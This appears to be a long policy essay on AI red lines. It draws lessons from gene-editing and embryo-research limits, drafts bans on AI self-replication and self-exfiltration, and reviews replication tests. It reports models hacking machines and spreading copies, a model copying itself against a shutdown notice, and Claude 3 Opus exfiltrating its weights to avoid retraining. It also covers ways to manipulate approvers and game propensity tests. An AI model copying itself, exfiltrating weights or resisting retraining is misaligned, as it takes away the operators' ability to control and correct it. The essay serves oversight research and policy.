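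The median can also move. Evans expects it to rise gradually as parents raise their children's scores to it. It would not rise at once, because moving people up to the median leaves it unchanged. If five people score 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, raising the lowest two to 100 lifts the average from 100 to 106, but the median is still 100. The median could rise a generation later, when the children of the people whose scores were raised inherit a better mix of genes. An AI limit defined by what is normal in the industry would have the same problem, because the industry could change what is normal.

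Evans looked for barriers that could hold, but he admits that he may instead be describing "how each barrier will eventually fall in turn."

### Did the barrier really fall?

Evans counts a barrier as fallen when most participants in the debate agree that it has, and by that measure he has a good case. Ricks (2021), in *Are we ready?*, quotes his judgement that the distinction "has lost its power" in the American and British debates that most influence science policy. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* cites the German Ethics Council, which saw a similar shift in opinion, from forbidding heritable editing while its risks were unknown to permitting it once they were known. Even Dickenson, Hasson and Darnovsky (2020), in *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable*, accept that the old consensus has collapsed, although they argue that it was correct.

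But the legal bans on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo remain in force. Evans's theory explains what ethicists find hard to defend, but legislators do not have to be as consistent.

The barrier's defenders can also reply that the difference in kind remains. A somatic mistake still ends with the patient, and descendants still cannot consent. Embryo testing chooses among combinations that the parents could have produced anyway, whereas editing can introduce a gene that neither parent has. But influential people changed how much weight they gave these facts. Evans accepts the biology, and even argues that barriers based on it tend to be stronger than barriers based on words such as "disease", but he argues that a biological fact cannot protect a line once people stop thinking it matters.

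Crossing one line does not always lead to crossing the next. Parents have been able to choose embryos for more than 35 years, and clinics are still not allowed to edit them. Britain made an exception for mitochondrial replacement and has not extended it to gene editing. The country's fertility regulator also decides which conditions are "serious" enough for embryo testing, and had approved about 600 when Evans wrote. He calls the word "hopelessly susceptible" to slipping, but thinks it can work in Britain because people there are readier than Americans to trust expert judgement. But even a trusted regulator with a steady process can keep allowing more, as the 600 approvals show.

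### Fourteen days

The limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory combines a natural break in development with a chosen number of days. As the ethicist Lunshof describes it, researchers must stop on the 14th day after fertilisation or when the *primitive streak* appears, whichever comes first. The streak, a band of cells that marks the future line from head to tail, usually forms around day 14.

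A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a 14-day limit on embryo research in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. The committee chose this point because an embryo can still split into identical twins until about then, which makes it hard to regard as one particular individual. But the biology did not settle the exact number, because embryos develop at slightly different speeds. And someone who thinks an embryo matters from fertilisation, or only once it can feel pain, has no reason to stop there. A count of days was useful because any inspector could check it against a laboratory's records.

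For about three decades the limit hardly restricted scientists, because they could not keep an embryo alive in a dish for much longer than a week. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 or 13 days and ended their experiments because of the rule. This was a success for the rule, since the teams could probably have continued and had good scientific reasons to do so.

Pressure to move the limit then grew quickly. In 2021 the influential International Society for Stem Cell Research took longer experiments off its list of prohibited work and proposed that committees review them case by case, where national law and public opinion allowed. The limit had lasted for more than 30 years while it was out of reach, but the society was ready to replace it only five years after scientists came close to it. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator backed a new limit of 28 days, but British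 law was harder to change because Parliament had to approve it.

The natural break also had problems. Lunshof reports that stem cells made from human skin cells organised themselves into clusters with something like a primitive streak. Nobody had fertilised an egg, so the 14-day count had no starting point, and the clusters were probably not embryos even though they had a streak. After long discussion, Lunshof's laboratory called them "synthetic human entities with embryo-like features". Natural breaks are harder to haggle over than numbers, but they hold only while the technology produces things that fall clearly on one side or the other.

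Lunshof concludes that biology offers only "lines in the sand" and that ethicists should work in the laboratory, where they can see new cases early. That is good advice for maintaining a line, but the scientists in 2016 stopped because someone had set a limit long before they needed it.

### Three questions for an AI line

These cases suggest three things to ask about any proposed limit on AI:

1. Is there a difference in kind at this point, or only a difference of degree?
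2. Does the reason for the line survive better technology?
3. If the line falls, what is the next step, and what would make that step easier?

The limit "no unauthorised copies" sets the threshold at zero, so a single unauthorised copy is a violation. Its weak point is the word "unauthorised". Copying a file is the same operation whoever orders it, so a permitted copy differs from a forbidden one only in who decided to make it. An agent with permission to run ten copies might start an eleventh to replace one that crashed. Ten are running, as before, and almost everyone would excuse it. An agent that starts an extra copy because it expects a crash has done something very similar, and so has one that keeps five in reserve.

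A clearer difference in kind appears where the operator loses control. If a copy runs on a computer the operator can switch off, the operator can end a mistake by deleting the copy. A copy elsewhere may survive the operator's attempt to end it and make more copies. Similarly, a mistake in somatic editing ends with the patient, while a mistake in heritable editing can spread to descendants. This is a good reason to put the firmest limit on self-exfiltration and to treat copying within the operator's own systems separately.

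A limit based only on the difficulty of shutting down AI copies would weaken as shutdown methods improved, unless more capable systems also got better at evading them. Better technology would not weaken the principle that people should decide how many AI systems exist. But that principle could still lose support, as respect for nature did in the gene-editing debate, if the people who hold it left the discussion.

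The likely next step is a standing permission for an agent to copy itself whenever a task requires it. After that, the copies might be allowed to authorise further copies, or to rent servers with money they earn. Volokh's cost mechanism would be powerful here, because hosting companies would serve agents with standing permissions by building services that let a program open an account, pay and start running without a person. An agent without permission could then use the same services. A regulator who allows authorised copying should therefore consider the services businesses will build for it as well as the copies themselves.

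A limit set by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, does much worse on the first question. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a California law of 2025 applies to developers of models above 10²⁶. Both thresholds trigger extra duties, not bans. There is no known change in a model at either threshold, and a model just below one is practically the same as a model just above it. Powers of ten stand out, which helps people agree on one, but if they give it up, the next one is ten times higher.

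The cuts needed to keep up with better algorithms also add up quickly. Let L be the limit today and g the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year. To keep the most capable permitted model at today's level, the limit after t years has to fall to

L / gᵗ.

If the limit on training compute is 10²⁶ operations and training efficiency triples every year, the limit has to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years to keep blocking the same models. If nobody lowers it, developers can then train a model that would have needed 27 times the limit at the start. These figures are illustrative, but any steady improvement in efficiency would weaken a fixed limit in the same way. The 14-day limit on embryo research did not have this problem, because an embryo on its 14th day is no more developed today than it was in 1984.

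Each new number would be open to bargaining. Developers could also shift effort to work that a training limit does not cover, such as giving a finished model more computing time on each problem. A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which companies to inspect, because setting it somewhat wrong leads to an unnecessary or missed inspection, and regulators can correct it without giving up a prohibition.

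If governments did want a ban based on compute, the most conspicuous limit would be the size of the largest training run so far. Governments could set it without a theory of how much compute is dangerous, and each developer could expect the others to think of the same limit. But developers would all need to know how big the largest run was, and a company that had kept a larger one secret would have to admit it or break the limit from the first day.

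## Wording a ban on self-replication and self-exfiltration

Researchers, ministers and campaigners have each written a similar sentence about AI systems that copy themselves, but a company could comply with one while breaking another.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produced the best-known version of this ban in Beijing in March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* requires that AI systems not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The clause extends to creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it covers a model that trains its own replacement.

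Two months later, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit used similar words to describe a severe risk, but they did not prohibit anything. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists "autonomous replication and adaptation" without "explicit human approval or permission" among the ways a system might evade oversight. The phrase comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which applied it to agents able to acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. Read literally, the "and" means the phrase excludes a system that copies itself but adapts badly.

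Stuart Russell wrote the strictest version, "No attempts at self-replication", for UNESCO in 2024. It makes no exception for approval. He argues that a system that can copy itself to other machines can escape being switched off, and that even a failed attempt shows "unacceptable intent". Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) quote the ban and his reasons in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Russell also signed the Beijing statement, as Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported, so he has supported bans both with and without an approval exception.

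Two later texts change other parts of the wording. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* addresses companies and drops the word "assistance". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines replication in order to test for it, and describes most exactly what an agent copies.

| Text | Who or what it covers | What the system copies | Where to | What would make it acceptable |
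|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | Any AI system "able to" do it | Itself, or a new system at least about as able | Not stated | "explicit human approval and assistance" |
| AI Seoul Summit | Models with the "capability or propensity" | Not stated | Not stated | "explicit human approval or permission" |
| Russell, 2024 | Any system that attempts it | Itself | Other machines | Nothing |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Companies that develop or deploy capable systems | The system itself | Not stated | "explicit human authorization" |
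| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | An agent that does it | Weights, application code and the software needed to run them | Other machines or clusters | "human supervision" |

In most of their experiments, Pan and colleagues told AI systems to copy themselves and then gave them no help. The instruction counts as approval but hardly as assistance. The Seoul wording therefore allows this kind of copying, because it requires only approval or permission, while the Beijing wording prohibits it, because it requires both approval and assistance. Supervision differs from approval, because an engineer can watch a system copy itself without having agreed to it.

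### Ability, tendency and act

The choice of verb matters even more, because it changes what the law requires of a developer. A law can forbid an AI system to copy itself, forbid companies to build a system that could copy itself, or forbid them to build one that tends to.

If the law forbids the act, the violation happens when the copy starts. The developer has to block copying, keep records and shut down any copy that gets through. But the first violation may be impossible to undo. Russell's ban on attempts partly addresses this by moving the violation earlier. He thinks a program could check for simple attempts fairly easily. That is plausible for an agent that sends a huge file to an unknown address, but less so for one that sends it in small pieces over several weeks. A ban on attempts also needs an exception for safety tests. Otherwise a laboratory that tries to induce an escape attempt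 inside a sealed system would break the law whenever it succeeded, which would discourage testing.

If the law forbids the ability to self-replicate, a developer can break it before anyone knows. A model may become able to copy itself halfway through training. It may also gain the ability after release, when a customer gives it better tools, which would put the developer in breach even though the developer had changed nothing. Developers would have to test repeatedly, and halt or withdraw any model found able to copy itself.

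"Able" can also mean having either the skill or the opportunity. Pan and colleagues divide self-replication into gaining access to another computer, transferring the files, installing the model, and starting the agent software. A good IT assistant does all of these for other programs every day. Eleven of the 32 systems they tested already had the skill, so a ban on it would cover many ordinary products. A skilled model that cannot reach its own weights lacks the opportunity to copy them, but it gains that opportunity if an administrator carelessly gives it a password. Banning the opportunity is more sensible than banning the skill, and such a ban would in effect be a security law.

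If the law forbids a tendency, or propensity, it has to state a rate. Suppose the limit is one attempt per million tasks, and a popular model performs 100 million tasks a day. The developer may then comply with the limit while its model makes

100,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 100 attempts a day.

Evidence of a model's propensity to self-replicate can also be unreliable. According to Pan and colleagues, propensity shows mainly in the text a model generates as it plans, while capability shows mainly in the full sequence of its actions. A developer could therefore improve a model's propensity score by training it to leave incriminating plans out of that text, without making it any less likely to self-replicate.

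The act makes the best red line of the three, because an inspector can establish that it happened and companies can still sell useful agents. Ability and propensity are better suited to deciding how strong a model's safeguards must be. Developers could still have duties before release. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told the US Senate that developers should have to prove their systems will not replicate themselves, and that regulators should remove from the market any system that does. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* likewise expects developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing lines. Few developers could supply such proof today, but if regulators accepted weaker evidence, a ban on the act would still apply.

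### Two short rules and seven cases

Here is a first attempt at each line:

- **Self-replication:** An AI system must not start a working copy of itself on another computer without human approval.
- **Self-exfiltration:** An AI system must not send its own weights outside its developer's or operator's control without human approval.

Both are short enough to remember. A good rule should also allow a copy that a responsible person can find and shut down, and forbid one that nobody can.

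| Case | Right answer | Replication draft | Exfiltration draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator starts 100 more instances of a model | Allow | Allows | Allows |
| An agent launches sub-agents to share its work | Allow, up to a limit | Depends on which server they run on | Allows |
| An agent copies its instructions and tools to another computer but calls the same hosted model | Allow, up to a limit | Unclear | Allows |
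| An agent backs up its weights inside the company | Allow | Allows | Allows |
| An agent sends its weights to an outside server | Forbid | Allows until the copy runs | Forbids, unless a human approved |
| An agent installs a downloadable model on a rented server at a user's request | Allow | Allows, if a user may approve | Unclear |
| A model trains a successor | Leave to a limit on self-improvement | Allows | Allows |

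The replication draft handles sub-agents badly. A sub-agent is often another session with the same model, given its own instructions. The hosting company sends each session to whichever server is free, so the draft would forbid a sub-agent on one server and allow an identical one on another. The agent that launched them could not tell which one was forbidden.

The hosted-model case is hard because an agent has, besides its model, instructions, tools and a program that connects them, all of which fit easily on a laptop. Pan and colleagues do not count a duplicate of these parts as a full replica if it still depends on a model on someone else's servers, because both agents stop when the provider shuts down the model. That is a good reason to keep this case out of a red line, but it can still cause harm. AI companies have tested whether their models can write a *worm*, a program that spreads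 from computer to computer, that gets instructions from a hosted model for breaking into the next one. Such a worm could do a lot of damage before the provider cut it off. A ban on breaking into computers, which is also on the World Economic Forum list, deals with that harm more directly.

The exfiltration draft covers the central case, an agent that sends its weights to an outside server. But it applies only to the agent's "own" weights, so two agents built on different models could send out each other's without violating it. It also makes little sense for downloadable models. Their weights are already outside the developer's control, so the draft could be read as forbidding every transfer of them or none.

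Neither draft covers a successor that is a wholly new model, which is reasonable if another rule does. This leaves another loophole, because an agent could change one number among billions in its weights and start the result, and a lawyer could say that this is a new model and not a copy. The Beijing clause closes the loophole by including new systems of similar ability, but it also covers much ordinary AI research.

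### Why "approval" is the weakest word

Better definitions alone would fix most of these faults. The phrase "without human approval" is a more serious problem because it permits any otherwise forbidden case that a human approves.

The existing texts rarely say which human must give approval. If a thief steals a model and orders it to copy itself to a hundred servers, the model has explicit human approval. So does an agent that persuades a junior employee to click "yes". The Future Society reports that participants at the 2025 London meeting expected that capable models might manipulate people into getting round restrictions for them. A user's request can't be enough either, at least for weights that belong to someone else. The OECD.AI essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says that a system should refuse to cross a behavioural red line even when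 a user explicitly instructs it to. Approval therefore has to come from someone with authority over both the model and the computer it will run on, and the rule has to identify that person.

Another question is how specific the approval must be. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues asked an AI system to read a notice about its own replacement and to "maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade. The system copied itself to another server, although nobody had told it to and the notice gave its self-replication risk as the reason for shutting it down. Even so, a company could plausibly claim that the instruction to keep the service running implied permission. The word "explicit" in the Beijing clause is meant to prevent this argument, but it is easily left out. Zeng, Guan and colleagues were sympathetic to the clause, yet they omitted the word when they summarised the clause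 in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*.

The strictest rule would require separate approval for every copy, but that would take too much staff time. If a company ran 1,000 agents and each launched 20 sub-agents a day, it would have 20,000 requests to review daily. At 30 seconds each, they would take about 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 people. The company would soon tell the reviewers to approve requests faster, or give the job to another AI system. The London participants predicted something similar at a higher level, with governments and companies citing national security and claiming that superficial human oversight was enough.

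So a practical rule has to accept standing permissions, which let an agent make copies later without asking again. The broader the permission, the more dangerous it is. Letting an agent run up to ten copies on two named servers until Friday is quite safe, but a permission to copy "as needed" is close to no rule at all, especially if the copies inherit it. If every copy may start ten more, the third generation has 1,000 copies and the sixth has a million, all of them approved. A permission should therefore limit the total number of copies, including copies of copies.

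The timing of approval also matters. If an operator may approve a copy after it is made, almost no copy will count as a violation, because approving it is easier than reporting it.

The World Economic Forum article shows how easily these questions are overlooked. Its introduction refers to "unauthorized" self-replication, but its list forbids systems to copy themselves "autonomously". An agent that copies itself autonomously under a standing permission would violate the list's wording but not the introduction's.

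### One revision and what it costs

A better draft replaces approval with a fact that an inspector can look up. Before any copying, a person enters the permitted computers in a register:

- **Self-replication:** An AI system must not start a copy of itself except on the computers, and up to the number, that its operator has registered.
- **Self-exfiltration:** An AI system must not send, or try to send, any part of an unpublished model's weights to a computer that the developer has not registered.

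These rules need four supporting sentences:

1. A copy is any running model with the same weights or weights derived from them.
2. The number includes copies that other copies start.
3. Only people may change the register.
4. Each entry names a person who can shut the computers down, and lapses after 90 days.

Zeng and colleagues suggest something similar for power grids, the internet and other essential systems, where AI could expand its use of resources only within rules that human operators had set.

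The revision fixes most of the cases. Sub-agents are now legal on any registered server, up to the registered number. An agent that copies its tools and calls the same hosted model uses up part of that number. Two agents can't evade the exfiltration rule by sending each other's weights, because the rule covers every unpublished model. Changing one weight no longer helps, because a derived model counts as a copy. But a successor trained from scratch is still outside both rules.

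Safety tests also become simpler, because a laboratory testing whether a model will try to escape can register the decoy server beforehand. The test then doesn't violate the ban, but an attempt to reach any other outside address still does.

The revisions have considerable drawbacks. The first drafts had 35 words between them, and the revised rules with their supporting sentences have 95. Nobody can tell whether a particular copy is legal without checking the register. If a customer asked an agent built on a downloadable model to install that model on a rented server, the agent would have to wait for the operator to register the server. A register may be unrealistic for people who run downloadable models at home. Russell's 2023 proposal would have made open-source copies register themselves and carry code that lets a regulator shut them down, but anyone who can edit the software could try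 to remove both features.

The exfiltration rule also forbids some harmless acts. An agent that emails an outside researcher a few hundred of a model's weights, for a chart in a joint paper, has sent "any part" of them. This restriction is probably worth accepting, because the researcher's colleague at the company can send the numbers instead, and a rule that allowed small parts would let an agent send many of them. The rule doesn't cover *distillation*, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one's answers. An agent could use distillation to reproduce many of its abilities elsewhere without sending any weights.

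The register does not solve the problem of approval either. An agent can deceive an employee into adding a server to it. A busy operator can register every computer it rents and renew the entries with one click every 90 days. In the example of the office assistant that starts forty copies for a big job, the owner's old permission would have lapsed, but the software might remind the owner to renew it. The register does give each entry a date and a name, so an investigator can find out who allowed the copying and how much they allowed.

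The revised replication rule also gives up the advantage of a limit of zero. An operator allowed to register 40 copies will ask for 400 when the next job is bigger. The exfiltration rule keeps its limit at zero, since no AI system may send any unpublished weights to an unregistered computer. If negotiators can protect only one of these rules from later exceptions, they should protect the exfiltration rule.

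## Testing whether AI systems can replicate themselves

Nobody can tell by inspecting a model's weights whether it could copy itself, so a ban on self-replication needs tests. Researchers have run such tests since at least 2023, but their main claims seem to contradict each other. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had already crossed the self-replication red line. In October 2026 two Anthropic researchers wrote that small models might be months away from copying themselves across household devices.

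Most of these experiments measure capability. Researchers tell a model to copy itself inside a network they control, then count how often it succeeds.

### The first announcement

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two models that anyone could download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. (The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.) They connected each model to a program that let it type commands and prompted it to plan three steps ahead. They told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial succeeded if a second system with the same functions was running at the end and did not depend on the first. The Qwen system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama system in five.

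Neither system refused to copy itself in any trial. Three of the Llama system's trials failed because it misinterpreted what a copy needed. It either left out the running model or started a dummy program in its place. In another failed trial, a system shut down its own model while looking for a fault.

The team first saw copying between two networked machines. It ran the repeat trials on one isolated machine for safety, so the original and the copy shared a computer. A law against starting a copy "on another computer" would not have covered those trials.

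In March 2025 Pan and colleagues extended the test to 32 systems, which had to copy themselves to a separate virtual computer using login details in the prompt. The researchers left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the systems had to identify what was missing. To pass, the copy had to answer a tester's greeting before a time limit of two hours for larger models and 40 minutes for smaller ones.

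Eleven systems passed at least once in ten trials. Two, built on Qwen 2.5 32B and a large Mistral model, passed seven times. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, passed three times. Some of the 21 systems that never passed may also be capable of self-replication, because a system with a true success rate of 5 per cent would fail all ten trials 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10).

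### Testing the skills one at a time

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tests four skills: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a system, installing them elsewhere, and keeping the copy running. The best-known result is for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

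Ten attempts make that a low bar. A model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. If complete replication took four steps, each with a 7 per cent success rate, and all had to work in a single run, the model would succeed in

0.07^4 ≈ 1 run in 42,000.

Real agents do better than this because they can retry a failed step, and Claude may have scored well above the passing threshold on many tasks. But the example shows why high scores on separate skills are weak evidence that a model can complete the whole process.

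*SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) used a stricter definition of self-replication, which required a copy to keep running and to work in different computing environments. Its findings were also more reassuring, as it reported significant obstacles to replication, including models' difficulty in retaining earlier information.

### Copies that nobody ordered

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, instead tested agents' propensity to replicate. They put agents in charge of a simulated online service and gave them goals such as keeping it fast when traffic rose. The agents could start more copies of their own service, but the instructions did not tell them to. The tests covered 21 models, with ten trials per setting, and more than half of the models showed a marked tendency to make more copies than the job needed.

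In the traffic test, Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated themselves in every trial. Qwen made more copies than it needed every time, 66 in all, while Claude made two per trial, never more than it needed. A test that only recorded whether they could replicate would have given them the same score.

The researchers then added an instruction not to use the computing cluster's resources, which conflicted with the goal of keeping the service fast. OpenAI's o4-mini went from replicating in 90 per cent of trials to 20 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating altogether. Claude Sonnet 4, which had made no surplus copies, ignored the restriction and replicated in all ten trials.

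The copying in these tests was much less serious than the kind a red line is meant to prevent. The paper defines replication as moving weights, code and supporting software to other machines without supervision, but in the traffic test an agent only had to use the cluster's standard command for adding instances, which companies use routinely. The results are more relevant to the office assistant with an old standing permission than to a model escaping from its developer.

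### Replication across several machines

Earlier teams had given the agent access to the target computer. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported tests in which the agent had to gain access itself and then install a model on the computer. A run succeeded if the installed model answered requests.

| Model | What it copied | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
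|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | A Qwen model | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | A Qwen model | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5 | A Qwen model | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | A Qwen model | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
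| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but neither Claude nor GPT had access to its own weights, so the researchers gave them a Qwen model to copy. Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. Qwen3.6-27B was the most successful of these, matching GPT-5.4 while running on a single data-centre chip that rents for one to two dollars an hour.

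Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their headline rates to measure what a model can do when it attempts the task. That is the right choice for downloadable models, since people can train away the refusals. For a closed model, the rate over all runs is also informative. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting those runs lowers its success rate from 33 to 15 per cent.

The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on one machine with a single prompt, and it spread to three more in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The four machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

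One successful chain shows that this can happen but not how often. For Qwen3.5-122B, the researchers tested each step separately, starting from a copy that had worked. It succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third, excluding refusals. With one attempt at each step, a complete chain would therefore succeed about

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001,

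or once in a thousand tries. That is a poor rate, but a copy could try repeatedly. A population of copies grows if each one makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down. At 9 per cent per attempt, that takes 12 attempts. At 30 to 60 minutes each, a copy would need 6 to 12 hours and a supply of suitable targets.

Suitable targets would be scarce outside the laboratory. The researchers built target machines with one easily exploited flaw each and none of the usual defences, and told the agent where to find them. Each target also needed a powerful chip with enough memory to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to replication on the open internet, but they did not test this.

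Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, as saying that "what is genuinely new is the trajectory". The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months and is far too large to be chance. The newest Claude and GPT models in the table came out in February and March 2026, so their rates probably understate what current models can do.

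### Small models on cheap devices

The most recent results are from October 2026, when Zhou and Freeman asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether replication needs expensive hardware. They ran a 26-billion-weight model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 100-word answer (about 130 tokens) would take more than five minutes.

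Zhou and Freeman also tested whether models could spread through eight cloud machines set up to mimic Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread to all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but could not combine them reliably. Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate, though they call this a rough estimate.

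Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. He objected that the researchers had told the models to spread and had left the target machines open without a login. The first objection is weak, because testing whether models can spread requires telling them to try. The second is a serious limitation, and the researchers called their result an upper bound on real-world success.

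More importantly for the red line, the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. This was not self-replication by the Fudan team's definition, which requires a copy that has the same functions as the original and doesn't depend on it. Zhou and Freeman describe GLM-5.2 as capable of "end to end replication" in their simplified tests, but they also wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", as Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*.

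### "Surpassed" and "lowest risk"

In 2024, Pan and colleagues announced that AI had surpassed the self-replication red line. OpenAI and Google had recently reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for o1 and Gemini 1.0. These conclusions could all be right, because the researchers tested different models on different tasks.

The companies split replication into separate tasks. According to a comparison Pan and colleagues published in 2025, the companies' models had to install a small downloadable model, Mistral 7B, instead of copying themselves. Google DeepMind's tasks included obtaining a computer from a real cloud service, and OpenAI's included setting up a Bitcoin wallet. The Fudan systems had to complete the whole process, but they started with much more than the companies' models did. In 2024 they had their own files and a machine able to run two copies, and in 2025 they had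 login details for the target machine. An escaped model would first have to obtain these things, and the companies' tests focused more on that stage.

The supporting software also differed. Before each command, the Fudan team had models write out what they understood, what was missing and what to do next. The team argued that the companies' software had failed to bring out their models' full ability, and that the companies had published too little about it for others to check. This is a strong criticism of any reassuring result, because a model that fails with one set of tools may succeed when somebody else uses a better one. But the Fudan team did not test o1 or Gemini with its own software, so its results do not show that the companies' ratings were wrong.

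Whether the systems crossed a red line depends on how the line is worded. They crossed Russell's, which bans any attempt at self-replication, and arguably the Global Call's, which bans systems capable of it. They did not cross a line against copying without human approval, because the researchers had told them to copy themselves. The team had shown that the systems could replicate, but the word "surpassed" in the paper's title made this sound like a breach that everyone would recognise.

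### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model crosses a line with probability p each time it faces a certain situation. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough runs that a model with that rate would pass them all no more than 5 per cent of the time:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

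Testers need 299 runs with no crossings to rule out a crossing rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. They need 2,995 to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. If one run is a crossing, they need 473 runs in total to rule out a rate above 1 per cent. If the limit is zero, a single crossing breaches it.

By this measure, the zero scores in Palisade's table are weak evidence. GPT-5 failed all 47 runs, which rules out only a success rate above about 6 per cent, so it may have been as capable as Opus 4, which succeeded twice in 36 runs. GPT-5.1 failed all 85 of its runs, which rules out a rate above 3.5 per cent. The positive results are also imprecise. GLM-5.2 succeeded in four of five trials, which is consistent with a true rate from about 38 to 96 per cent.

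More runs would be affordable, since 299 runs of a small model would cost about $600 in computing, at up to an hour each on a chip that costs two dollars an hour. But even a rate just under 1 per cent is high for a product in wide use. At that rate, an agent that faced the same situation 1,000 times a day could cross the line almost ten times a day.

The calculation is also valid only if the tests resemble the situations the model will meet in use. Repeating one prompt 299 times measures only how the model responds to that prompt. If a model misbehaves only in a situation that comes up once in 1,000 tasks, a random sample of 299 tasks has a 74 per cent chance of missing it (0.999^299). More runs won't reveal the problem if the testers never include that situation.

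In an experiment that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in the comparison condition. A tester who used only the comparison condition would have had a 22 per cent chance of seeing 299 runs in a row without exfiltration (0.995^299).

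Copies may also behave differently from the model that passed the test. In Anthropic's experiments, small models could leave notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan reports that the success rate for setting up a model on a new device rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones, an improvement that a test of the original alone would have missed.

Tests that find no attempts at self-replication are still useful if the testers state what the tests cover. The UK AI Security Institute found no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, according to Air and colleagues, even as measured capability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. This is reasonable evidence that models of that period did not usually try to copy themselves without a prompt or some special pressure.

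### A line crossed without anyone noticing

After checking the release dates of the models it had tested, the Fudan team concluded that some may have been able to replicate by June 2024, six months before its first announcement. If the red line was a model's ability to copy itself when told to, developers may have crossed it by releasing an ordinary product, without anyone knowing. By contrast, He Jiankui's experiment had a date, a person responsible and children whose DNA others could examine.

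The announcement did not lead to a ban or a recall. The models were already in wide use, and developers went on to release stronger ones. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI had both once listed autonomous replication as a capability that required safeguards, but later stopped treating it as a trigger for them. They may have had good reasons, since a model that can install software on a computer it already has access to is not very dangerous. But if the red line is taken literally, it was crossed without consequences.

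Repeated claims about self-replication make the next warning easier to dismiss. The Fudan team announced in 2024 that AI had passed the self-replication red line. Palisade said in 2026 that self-replication was "no longer hypothetical", and five months later Anthropic's researchers warned that it might soon be possible on household devices. A minister without time to read the papers could reasonably conclude that researchers keep announcing the same thing and nothing happens.

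Capability results would weaken a red line less if researchers presented them as early warnings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* separates "yellow lines", which are warning signs, from "red lines", which are intolerable thresholds. A yellow line can move as tests improve, and crossing it does not necessarily mean that the prohibition has failed.

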